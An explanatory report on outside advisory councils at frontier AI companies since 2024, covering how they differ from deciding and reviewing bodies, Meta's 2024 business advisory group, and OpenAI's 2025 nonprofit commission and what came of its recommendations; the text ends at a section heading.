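# Expert advisory councils at frontier AI companies since 2024

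## What an advisory council is and whom it advises

In this report, an advisory council is a standing or temporary group of outsiders who give a company advice that it is free to reject. Such groups are also called commissions, boards and networks, among other names. The companies they advise are frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have convened councils of outside experts on mental health, philanthropy, national security, economics, education and business strategy. In September 2026 nine mathematicians formed their own council to advise any lab whose models affect their field.

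Because the company can reject the advice, a list of distinguished members is little evidence of a council's influence. That influence depends more on which part of the company receives the advice and on what the members can do if nobody there acts on it.

### How authority runs in a frontier lab

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and it delegates some of its work to committees of a few directors each. Executives run the business day to day. Below them, product and safety teams build and test the models and prepare them for release.

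The frontier labs have changed the top of this chain. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the shares when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and investors held the rest. The Foundation has formal control despite its minority stake, because it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. That control may mean less than it seems to, because almost the same people sat on both boards, as Transformer pointed out in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and the parent's directors were therefore largely supervising themselves. OpenAI has since added directors,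 including two bank chief executives in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It has had public shareholders since its record IPO in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), but a trust with no financial stake in the company has the right to elect a majority of its board.

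Directors have votes and legal duties that outside advisers do not have. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses that, under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, in safety and security decisions.

Advisers therefore have no place of their own in the chain; the company invites them and chooses where in it they advise. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI (the "well-being council") mostly advises teams. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council began with an in-person session where members met the staff they would advise. The nonprofit commission, a temporary group that advised OpenAI from April to July 2025, dealt with the parent at the top of the chain. The mathematicians' group, the Advisory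 Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), is not attached to any company. It is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and posts its recommendations online.

The part of the company a council advises limits what its advice can change. A product team can rewrite a notification after talking to a psychologist, but more senior people, whom the psychologist may never meet, usually decide whether to launch the product at all.

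### Deciding, reviewing and advising

A deciding body has binding authority, meaning it can make or stop a decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, is one because it can halt the release of a new model. A deciding body can also sit outside the company, like Meta's Oversight Board, which can override the company's decisions about what may appear on Facebook and Instagram. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes it as the only ethics board in practice at the time whose decisions bound a company. The paper cautions that an outside board gets its power from a contract, so a company that defies the board faces, at worst, liability for breaking that contract.

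A reviewing body has a guaranteed right to see what the company is doing but cannot stop anything. Such arrangements are less common. One example is the role of Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He has decision-making power on that committee but only reviews at OpenAI's commercial company, where he is not a voting director. Under the agreement with California's attorney general, he has "full observation rights" at all the company's board meetings and access to the information it receives about AI safety decisions, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*.

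An advisory body has neither power. When OpenAI introduced the well-being council, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The mathematicians in AGMAI write in the group's public description of itself, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that they have no decision-making power at any AI company and that responsibility stays with the company.

Titles don't reliably show these differences, and some bodies have more than one role. Anthropic's trustees advise its leadership on major decisions and also elect directors, and executives presumably listen more closely to an adviser who can change the board. The differences matter in practice when the company disagrees with the body. A deciding body can block the company's plan, while a reviewing body cannot but will know about the plan and the evidence behind it. An advisory council may not learn of the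 plan until it is announced publicly. In 2022, for example, Axon, the company that makes Taser stun weapons, announced without first consulting its ethics board that it would develop Taser-equipped drones for use in schools. Nine of the board's eleven members publicly resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount.

### Six questions to ask of any council

Six questions help establish how much room a council has to act: who appoints the members, what its remit covers, what members can see, whether anyone publishes the advice, whether the company must answer it, and how members leave. Most of these correspond to design choices that Schuett and colleagues set out for ethics boards. They also ask whether a board's decisions are binding, but an advisory council's are not, so the question here is the weaker one of whether the company must reply.

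The rules for appointing and removing members determine who gets to speak. A company that picks its own advisers can leave out the people most likely to object, and if it also picks their successors, it can steer the council over time. Poor choices can also end a council, as Google found in 2019 when two appointees provoked petitions among its staff. Schuett and colleagues prefer that a separate committee choose the first members and the board choose later ones. They would permit removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never because of the substance of a member's views. Without a rule like this, a member who wants to stay has a reason to hold back.

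OpenAI's well-being council had eight members at its launch, as Becker's Behavioral Health reported in *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement listed six, with no explanation of the change.

A council's remit is the set of subjects on which the company has asked for its advice. In choosing the remit, the company can settle a contested question before the council first meets. Anthropic (2025) asked its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council to help it find and develop applications that strengthen the capabilities of the United States and its close allies. A member who doubted that Anthropic should build such applications would be addressing a question the company had not asked.

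A council's advice is limited by the information it can access, and outside boards depend on public material and whatever the company shares. Schuett and colleagues write that the company may, intentionally or not, withhold facts, overstate them, deliver them late or bury them in long documents. They suggest that members gather some information themselves, for instance by getting to know a few trusted employees. That takes time, but they found no external ethics board that seemed to require full-time work. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year.

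The two remaining questions are whether a council's advice is made public and whether the company must respond to it. If the advice stays private, outsiders have only the company's account of what the council said and whether it mattered. A duty to respond would require the company to answer the advice and give reasons. The company could still reject the advice, but it would have to do so on the record. Such a duty would demand little of companies, yet they do not readily offer it. OpenAI made a looser commitment to the well-being council, saying it would "keep listening, learning, and sharing what comes out of this work."

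### How advice can work without authority

The simplest way for a council to influence a company is to provide information the company lacks. Before OpenAI formally launched the well-being council, it asked some of the future members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of those messages. This comes close to a documented effect, meaning a change in a product, policy or structure that public evidence links to a council's advice, but the only evidence is OpenAI's own account. The case was also easy because OpenAI wanted the advice and had little to lose by accepting it. A mathematician who commented on AGMAI's formation argued more sceptically that if the companies had cared about academic standards, they could have hired academics to help them.

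Private persuasion is harder to observe. An adviser with standing in a field may change an executive's mind in a conversation that neither of them mentions. Schuett and colleagues think seniority is especially important for boards that only advise, because directors and managers are more likely to take senior people seriously. Outsiders can seldom confirm or rule out such influence, so a council with no visible results may still have had an effect.

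A member can also put pressure on the company by resigning in public or threatening to, and advice that reaches the press may cause an outcry. The company's own employees may take the council's side, which is serious if they are hard to replace. Threatening to resign is probably more effective than resigning, because a member who has resigned no longer has anyone inside the company to persuade. The threat also depends on how freely the member can speak. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) reports that the mathematicians are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements. Those requirements could matter a good deal, since the facts most damaging to a company are likely to be among those it shares in confidence.

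A published standard works differently because people with no connection to the council can use it. AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI labs should release mathematical results, received more than 600 replies, and issued recommendations to all such labs on 29 September 2026. In the opening of *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI also asked the labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. A week later, OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts produced by such a model. The next day another group, the Association for Human Mathematics, accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the advice in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). The accusation relied on AGMAI's most far-reaching request and did not mention that most of AGMAI's document concerns how to release results well.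 Neither AGMAI nor OpenAI could control this use of the recommendations, and a company cannot easily escape this kind of pressure by ceasing to consult the council.

### What the company gains

Besides advice, well-known members give a company credibility, or what Schuett and colleagues call "glamor", which it can use in public relations. Hairer thought it naïve to suppose that the labs would not spin whatever AGMAI said, but he joined the group anyway, partly because a refusal would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out of touch.

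Credibility helps a company most when a regulator has a decision to make about it. OpenAI named the members of its nonprofit commission in April 2025, when it needed the approval of California's attorney general to restructure. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) noted the timing and suggested that the commission was only partly about philanthropy. One critic quoted in Click2Houston's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (2025) called it "a calculated distraction". The timing does not prove the motive, but OpenAI did use the commission afterwards. When it announced the completed restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone*, it presented its new charitable spending as building on the commission's recommendations.

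Councils also supply contacts and, sometimes, staff. Anthropic said its national security advisers, who include former senators and senior officials, would help deepen its partnerships with government. Robert Ross, a physician and former head of a large health foundation, served on OpenAI's nonprofit commission and then on its well-being council. Overseers can also become employees. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). An adviser who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the company.

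The advice can still be useful even if the company gets these benefits. The credibility that members lend the company also gives them some leverage, because a resignation embarrasses a company only if it has publicized the member's involvement. But the company gains much of that credibility when it announces the council, before it has received any advice or had the chance to reject any.

### The councils, by date

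- 2024: Meta's advisory group of technology executives, on business strategy.
- April to July 2025: OpenAI's nonprofit commission, on the problems its philanthropy should address.
- 2025: Anthropic's separate advisory groups of economists and educators.
- 27 August 2025: Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, on government uses of AI.
- 14 October 2025: OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, on healthy interactions with ChatGPT and its video app, Sora.
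- By October 2025: OpenAI's Global Physician Network, whose clinicians help to test ChatGPT's responses and stand closer to its daily work than a council does.
- 21 September 2026: AGMAI, on how AI companies deal with mathematics and mathematicians.

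## Meta's 2024 advisory group of technology executives

On 22 May 2024 Meta announced the Meta Advisory Group, a council of four technology executives and investors who would advise its managers on business strategy. The Canadian Press' *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke joins Meta advisory council* (2024) listed the members. Patrick Collison runs the payments company Stripe, and Tobi Lütke runs Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Nat Friedman, an investor, used to head GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code. Charlie Songhurst, also an investor, once ran corporate strategy at Microsoft.

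Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, created the group. In a note to employees seen by Bloomberg (via NDTV), he wrote that he had "come to deeply respect" the four men and was grateful for their views as Meta took on "new opportunities with AI and the metaverse".

### What Meta asked the group to do

On its investor website, Meta describes the group's members as outside advisers whom its management "will periodically consult with on strategic opportunities related to our technology and product roadmap". A spokesperson similarly told Bloomberg that the group would offer insights and recommendations on "technological advancements, innovation and strategic growth opportunities".

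Both descriptions are about opportunities and do not mention ethics, safety or the well-being of users. The natural questions for the group were therefore which products Meta should build and how it could grow. The wording did not prevent members from warning that a product might hurt people, but Meta did not select them for their knowledge of such harms and gave them no stated responsibility for finding them.

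The remit suited Meta's situation that spring. In late April Zuckerberg had told investors that the company would raise its capital spending to push harder into AI, and that many of these efforts would not pay off immediately. Meta therefore had good reason to consult people who had built large technology businesses or invested in many small ones. It may also have hoped that their names would reassure shareholders. That would fit with putting the group's page on an investor website, though Meta has never given this as a reason.

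Meta distinguished the group from its board of directors, which then had 11 members. A Meta spokesperson told Bloomberg that the advisers are not elected by shareholders and have no fiduciary duty to the company, meaning no legal obligation to put its interests first. Meta did not pay them.

The point about elections matters less at Meta than at most companies. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) to shareholders, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the voting power, so he can decide who is elected to the board as well as choose his own advisers. Directors and advisers differ more in their duties. Directors must oversee the company whether or not its executives want their opinion, whereas the advisers depended on management to consult them. Bloomberg could not establish how often management planned to do so.

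The advisers were unpaid, but they had other reasons to please Meta. Meta had used Stripe since 2014, when it adopted the company's software for a "Buy" button on posts and advertisements, according to Business Insider's *Meta names four men to a new tech advisory council*. Friedman was funding AI startups, and Songhurst had invested in about 500 startups of various kinds. Early knowledge of Meta's plans could be valuable to any of the advisers. Meta's public description of the group contains no rules on confidentiality or conflicts of interest, though private agreements may well have covered both.

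### The criticism of its members

The first complaint was that all four advisers were white men. Duffy's CNN report, *Meta created an AI advisory council that's composed entirely of White men*, mentioned this alongside Meta's plan to invest tens of billions of dollars in AI that year. Several technology investors made the same complaint on X. HR Grapevine's *Why Meta's AI advisory council of only white males is bad* (2024) added that the men were all in their thirties and forties, and argued that Meta should have learned from OpenAI. OpenAI had formed an all-male board in November 2023 and appointed three women the following March, after months of criticism.

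TechCrunch's *Meta’s new AI council is comprised entirely of white men* (2024) objected that Meta had chosen businesspeople and entrepreneurs rather than ethicists or researchers. It also raised the concern that leaving out women and people of colour could perpetuate bias in AI systems.

The four strategy advisers could affect bias in Meta's models only indirectly, since they did not select training data or test its software. Their influence would have come earlier, when managers decided which products to fund and staff. People with similar careers may overlook the same customers and dangers at that stage, and the advisers' careers were very similar. Meta was probably getting fewer than four independent points of view, since Friedman and Songhurst had both worked for Microsoft or a company it owned, and Friedman sat on the board of the Arc Institute, a biomedical research nonprofit that Collison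 had co-founded.

Business Insider also noted that Meta formed the council in May 2024, six months after disbanding its Responsible AI division, a team of about 40 people who worked on the safety of its AI products during development and after release. The article called the council reminiscent of that division, but the two had little in common, and Meta did not present the council as a replacement. The division's employees examined Meta's own systems, while the council's four unpaid outside members were asked for advice on strategy and growth.

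Business Insider sent Meta questions about the group outside normal business hours, and Meta did not respond. Other outlets, such as The Hindu, reported the criticism alongside the description on Meta's website. Meta is not known to have responded publicly about its choice of members.

Meta's choice of members can still be defended. Companies routinely ask successful executives about strategy, and a specialist in algorithmic bias might have little to say about how to sell software to small businesses. Meta called the group the Meta Advisory Group, although much of the press called it an "AI council", which suggests a body responsible for how Meta uses AI. Meta's board of directors and the Oversight Board, which rules on content, both had more authority than the group. People of Color in Tech's *Meta’s AI Council Criticized For Excluding Women And People Of Color* (2024) acknowledged that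 both were also more diverse, and four of the 11 directors were women.

This answers the complaint that Meta had put the wrong people on an ethics panel, because the group was never an ethics panel. It is less persuasive as a defense of what Meta chose to seek advice on. The products Meta decides to build also determine which risks it will later have to manage, and it announced no comparable outside group to advise on those risks at the same stage. It could have appointed one without changing the business council.

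### From advisers to directors and staff

Within 14 months of the announcement, three of the four advisers had taken formal positions at Meta.

Songhurst was the first of the group to join Meta's board. Meta told regulators that the board had elected him a director with effect from 30 December 2024, just over seven months after the group began. The company announced his election on 6 January 2025, along with those of Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship, and John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Zuckerberg adds UFC’s Dana White, two others to board* (2025) noted that Songhurst was already advising Meta on AI products. His comment in Meta's announcement (2025) drew on what he had seen in the advisory group. The 2026 proxy statement lists his membership of the group as 2024 only, so he apparently gave up the advisory seat when he became a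 director. He also began to receive pay, partly in Meta shares.

Meta (2025) then announced that Collison and Dina Powell McCormick, a banker and former deputy national security adviser, would join the board on 15 April 2025. Zuckerberg praised their experience of supporting businesses and entrepreneurs. Four days before the appointment took effect, Axios' *Meta adds Dina Powell McCormick, Patrick Collison to board* (2025) described Collison as "formerly" part of the advisory group. It is not public whether he left the group to become a director or for another reason.

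Friedman moved from the advisory group to Meta's staff. In a memo of 30 June 2025, published by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division combining the company's AI work. Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, would lead it as chief AI officer, alongside Friedman, who would also head AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg wrote that after a year in the advisory group, Friedman "already has a good sense of our roadmap and what we need to do". According to Fortune, Friedman reported to Wang under a reorganisation that August. Public reports neither confirm that he still held the post in late 2026 nor record his departure.

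Friedman's recruitment also involved money for his investment business. Huang and Weinberg reported in *Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross* that Meta was negotiating to hire Friedman and his partner Daniel Gross and to buy out part of their venture fund. The 2026 proxy statement discloses that Meta made minority investments in 2025 in partnerships managed by their firm, NFDG, and that Collison had a stake in one of them. Meta's board considered this, along with Meta's payments to Stripe and Stripe's ad purchases from Meta, and concluded that Collison was still an independent director. It reached the same conclusion about Songhurst. The statement's explanation of these decisions does not discuss either man's time as an adviser.

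Lütke is the only one of the four with no other known position at Meta.

### Was the group a route into the company?

Three moves out of four is a high rate, and in Friedman's case Zuckerberg connected the two roles. A year of consultation had taught Friedman enough about Meta's plans for him to start work quickly. Fintool's *Charles Songhurst*, a summary of Meta's filings, adds that management or the board identified Songhurst as a candidate, and that he served in the group before his election. An advisory group lets an executive learn how an adviser thinks while the adviser learns how the company works, and either can withdraw without the embarrassment of a failed appointment.

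The group did not necessarily cause the appointments. Zuckerberg chose these advisers because he already admired them, and he might have offered them the same jobs without it. Friedman also had ties to Wang and Scale AI. White, Elkann and Powell McCormick became directors without first serving in the group, so membership was not a requirement. Powell McCormick later left the board, worked as an adviser to Meta and became its president and vice chairman in 2026. Meta evidently moves people between advisory, board and management roles whether or not they have belonged to a formal council. An adviser to OpenAI has also joined that company's staff.

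At most, the evidence suggests that membership probably made some of these moves easier. There is no sign that Meta planned the group as a recruiting scheme. Such moves may not be a defect in a business council, because a company gains if a useful adviser agrees to take on more responsibility. They would be more troubling in a group that was supposed to criticise the company.

The new positions gave the former advisers much greater formal power over the subjects they had discussed. Songhurst now chairs the board's risk and strategy committee, which Meta established in June 2025 and which met only twice that year. The committee reviews strategic initiatives in technology and product development, among other areas, and recommends to the full board how to balance growth against risk. Its responsibilities overlap heavily with those of the advisory group.

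A separate audit and privacy committee oversees whether products comply with the rules on generative AI, cybersecurity and the well-being of young people. Neither Songhurst nor Collison belongs to it, but as directors both share the full board's responsibility for overseeing risk, which they did not have as advisers.

### Whether the group still exists

Meta's page about the group listed only one member, Lütke, in a copy from about January 2026. The company has apparently neither announced replacements for the other three nor said that it closed the group. The page may have been out of date, or Meta may have continued to consult Lütke alone. Public sources do not establish whether the group still existed in late 2026.

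Little is publicly known about how the group worked. Meta has published no recommendations, minutes or reports from it, and no response to any advice it gave. The company set no public term length or removal procedure for members, and it did not promise to respond to their advice. Zuckerberg's remark about Friedman is the best evidence of what members could see, and it suggests that managers showed them unpublished product plans. It is unknown whether members also saw safety test results.

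Some of this silence is to be expected, because publishing useful advice about a product roadmap would reveal the roadmap to competitors. Meta therefore had reason to keep the advice private even if it followed all of it. Meta made large changes to its AI organisation in 2025, after a year of consulting the four men, but no public document attributes any of those changes to their advice. The later appointments are evidence that Zuckerberg valued three of the advisers, but they do not show that he adopted any of their recommendations.

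## OpenAI's commission on its nonprofit

The commission that OpenAI convened in April 2025 published all its recommendations in a 35-page report, whereas Meta's advisers left no published advice. Outsiders can therefore compare the commission's advice with what OpenAI later did. The commission's effect is harder to determine, because a coalition of charities and two state attorneys general were pressing OpenAI on some of the same points, and the attorneys general had legal powers over the company that the commission lacked.

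### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI outlined a reorganisation in which its nonprofit parent would give up control of the business but keep a large block of shares in it. Profit (2025), a Pakistani business magazine, described the commission as part of that reorganisation. OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough money from investors while the nonprofit was in charge. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish the reorganisation by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank.

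By then the nonprofit did little charitable work of its own. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI incorporated its for-profit business, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026). OpenAI's tax form for 2024 shows grants of about $7.6 million.

The plan needed approval from Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, whose office checks that charities use their assets for their original purposes. By January 2025, news outlets were reporting that California was investigating the conversion, according to Charity Navigator's *Openai Inc*. In early April, a group of nonprofits and labour organisations petitioned Bonta to stop OpenAI, saying it had allowed charitable assets to be used for private profit.

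Much of the opposition gathered in a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, which had more than 60 member organisations by January 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Its members had in mind a precedent from the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only after they had permanently set aside their charitable assets. The money went to new foundations, such as the California Endowment, with boards separate from the insurers' own.

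### The members and whom they heard

On 2 April 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that its board had directed the company to convene a commission to help OpenAI's philanthropy understand the most urgent problems that nonprofits face. The commission would submit its findings within 90 days, and the board promised to consider them "well before the end of 2025". The commission's task did not include the disputed question of who should control OpenAI.

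OpenAI (2025) named four advisers and a convener on 15 April:

- Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union in 1962.
- Monica Lozano, a former newspaper publisher who had run an education foundation and chaired the governing board of the University of California.
- Robert Ross, who led the California Endowment for more than two decades.
- Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor who had co-chaired the ONE Campaign against poverty.
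- Daniel Zingale, the convener, who had advised California governors of both parties and had also been an executive at the California Endowment.

Two of the five therefore came from a foundation created by one of the insurance conversions, and Ross had helped lead that conversion. Both knew the model that OpenAI's opponents wanted it to follow.

In its covering letter, The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) said it had consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months, through seven community listening sessions, written requests for input and smaller meetings. It added that these organisations represent more than 7 million Americans, but did not explain how it arrived at this figure for their reach. Most of the groups it listed were Californian, and a few, including Huerta's own foundation and the California Endowment, had ties to the commissioners.

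The list also includes determined critics of OpenAI. LatinoProsperity, whose chief executive helps lead Eyes on OpenAI, took part, as did Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose staff write the Not For Private Gain reviews of OpenAI's restructuring. The commissioners wrote in the report that some communities had told them they distrusted the exercise itself.

OpenAI gave the members what they called "unfettered access" to its most senior AI researchers. Zingale told Newsday that the commission had decided early to have no contact with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to stay independent, but Altman sat on the board that would receive the report. Nothing in the report suggests that the members saw the company's negotiations with investors or the attorneys general, which would settle how much the nonprofit owned and controlled.

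### What the report recommended

The commission published its report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*, on 17 July 2025. Its central argument about control is that AI is "too consequential" for any single sector, including the private sector, to govern alone. Companies answer to investors, and the commissioners did not want to leave this to government either. Zingale described the nonprofit as part of a "common sector" in which the public could take part.

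Because a charity controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold the organisation to its charitable purpose. The commission called OpenAI the only major AI organisation accountable in this way. OpenAI had been trying to weaken that accountability, but the commission advised it to treat the oversight as a strength and accept it permanently.

The commission wanted the nonprofit to be independent, with directors who put its public mission first, strict rules on conflicts of interest, and protection from interference by the for-profit business. It did not ask for two separate boards, the main feature of the health foundations that Ross and Zingale knew. It asked for a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets but did not say how large a share of the company the nonprofit should own.

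The commission recommended that the company guarantee the nonprofit enough money to run its own programmes permanently. It asked for a fast emergency fund for community groups that had lost support from other donors, and for longer-term spending on local organising, education, health care, housing and public understanding of AI. Its more unusual suggestions included paying an "AI dividend" in a rural or tribal region where automation had displaced workers, funding parks as AI-free spaces, and paying civil society groups to probe AI systems for dangers. The commission also wanted a written commitment that a human would always lead the nonprofit, which Zingale called a serious recommendation and "a sign of the times".

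The proposals on public participation were the most demanding. The nonprofit would publish its grants and investment decisions in plain language, along with an annual account of its mistakes. People who gave input would be able to see how it had changed the nonprofit's actions, "or why it did not". This amounts to a duty to respond, which OpenAI had not accepted towards the commission.

A company could do very little and still claim to be following many of the report's suggestions. The commissioners gave no sums and almost no deadlines, and they often wrote "may" or "could" rather than "must". Even the recommendations chapter is subtitled "What May Happen Now to Honor the Charter and the People".

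OpenAI's board replied the same day in a short statement. It thanked the members, described their findings as independent and called their contributions "valuable input", but neither accepted nor rejected any particular recommendation.

### Nonprofit control was already settled

Newsday's article on the commission's advice opened with the message that a nonprofit should continue to control OpenAI. OpenAI had already dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. It did so on 5 May 2025, 20 days after naming the advisers and ten weeks before they reported.

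The report therefore cannot have caused the reversal. A member might have influenced the board privately in those first weeks, but there is no public evidence of it, and other pressures are enough to explain the decision. Bonta's office was examining the plan, the coalition had petitioned him, and in April former employees had asked both attorneys general to block the conversion. Elon Musk, an early donor, was also suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

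In July, after the May decision, OpenAI had still not said how much of the new corporation the nonprofit would own, and it was still negotiating with regulators over how much control the nonprofit's board would keep. The commission could in principle have influenced those terms.

### The fund for community groups

One day after the report appeared, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations. The company wrote in *A $50 million fund to build with communities* that it was "answering the call from the Commission" for immediate help to frontline groups. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI launches US$50 million fund to support nonprofits, community organizations* (2025) called the fund the first action to follow the report.

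The fund is the commission's clearest documented effect. OpenAI itself linked it to the commission, it resembles the emergency fund in the report, and its eventual name, the People-First AI Fund, echoes the report's title. OpenAI is unlikely to have designed it overnight, so it had probably seen the recommendation in draft or was already preparing something similar. OpenAI chose the amount. The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits the commission with recommending a $50 million fund, but the commissioners had asked only for "a substantial demonstrated commitment".

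The People-First AI Fund paid out more slowly than an emergency fund should. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, applications opened in September 2025, and the first $40.5 million went to 208 organisations in December. The remaining $9.5 million followed in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described the December grants as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment so far, and they were more than five times what the nonprofit had given in all of 2024. But Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the sum "embarrassingly small" for an organisation with OpenAI's resources.

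Recipients could spend the grants as they wished, and some of the money went to critics. PICO California, a network of religious and community organisers that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 after a fairly light application. The grant put no limits on its advocacy beyond those that apply to every American charity, and PICO said it would stay in the coalition.

A second $50 million went to 163 nonprofits in October 2026. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists community services, arts and culture, and local journalism as that round's priorities. The commissioners had asked for money for the arts and local media, so their influence seems to have lasted beyond the first announcement. The Foundation lets grantees use any company's tools or none, although Fortune had speculated in April 2025 that OpenAI's philanthropy might pay charities to buy OpenAI's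 products. The Foundation still presented the grants as a way for charities to explore AI. Zingale had wanted some of the money to go to "human to human activities".

### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, after the two attorneys general secured 20 concessions. Several resemble the commission's advice on governance. The table compares these concessions with the advice and shows what Not For Private Gain found in September 2026.

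| Commission's advice, July 2025 | Terms agreed with the attorneys general, October 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors put the public mission first | Nonprofit directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public | No announced change, but nearly all of them also sit on the company's board |
| Protection from for-profit interference | Within a year, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | No such director yet |
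| Strict rules on conflicts of interest | The company keeps a conflicts policy and three committees of independent directors | Details of the policy and the committees' members not public |
| Regular public reports on the mission | The company publishes one at least every year | None yet; the first due soon |
| Guaranteed resources | The company supplies staff and resources free of charge | No sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
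| Continued oversight by the attorneys general | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice of certain major changes | Nothing public about the meetings |

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for the middle column. They could object to the restructuring, and they turned general principles into deadlines and contractual rights. They also obtained safety terms that the commission had not drafted. The commission's report may have made some of these terms easier to request, since OpenAI's own advisers had publicly endorsed the ideas. However, neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general have produced evidence that the report changed any of the terms.

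It is similarly hard to tell how much the commission contributed to the nonprofit's new wealth. The commission had asked OpenAI to give the nonprofit far more resources, and the restructuring left the nonprofit with a stake then worth about $130 billion. But the December 2024 plan had also promised the nonprofit a large shareholding, and the commission took no part in the talks that set its final size. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, puts the stake's value at the end of 2025 at $167 billion, including rights to further shares. The nonprofit had begun that year with about $14 million on hand.

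When OpenAI restructured, its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. The commission had recommended health spending and independent safety research, among many other things, but its first priority was community organisations and economic opportunity. The two rounds of the People-First AI Fund, which supports that priority, amount to 0.4 percent of the $25 billion.

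### The Foundation's conduct in 2026

In March 2026 the Foundation promised to grant at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved that much and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported that the plans include an initial $250 million to help people through the economic effects of AI. This is closer to the commission's first priority than the $25 billion pledge was.

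A billion dollars is less than 1 percent of the Foundation's assets. American law requires most large private foundations to pay out 5 percent a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity and has no such minimum. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Aprill, explains how it continues to qualify as a public charity. The commission did not recommend a voluntary minimum.

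The commission's advice on independence has had less success. The two bank executives who became directors in July 2026 joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board (Сизов, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, 2026). If he stays off the company's board, he would be the second director serving only the Foundation, which the attorneys general required by late October. The Foundation began looking for an executive director in March and still had none in September.

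OpenAI's leaders seem to have a narrower idea of the nonprofit than the commissioners did. The commissioners hoped it would behave "more like an architect than a grant administrator". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

The proposals on public participation have had the least visible effect. The Foundation says feedback from communities helped it choose its 2026 grant priorities, but it has not announced a permanent way for the public to influence its decisions or learn why it rejected a suggestion. The commission disbanded after reporting, so its members had no official role in following up. They had hoped for an independent public report card on OpenAI and its rivals after a year. None seems to have appeared, although Not For Private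 Gain's review partly serves that purpose for the attorneys general's terms.

During the Musk lawsuit, OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, which the commission had consulted and quoted in its report. OpenAI demanded their internal communications and looked for links to Musk. Ross called the subpoenas "distressing".

### Did OpenAI form the commission to win approval?

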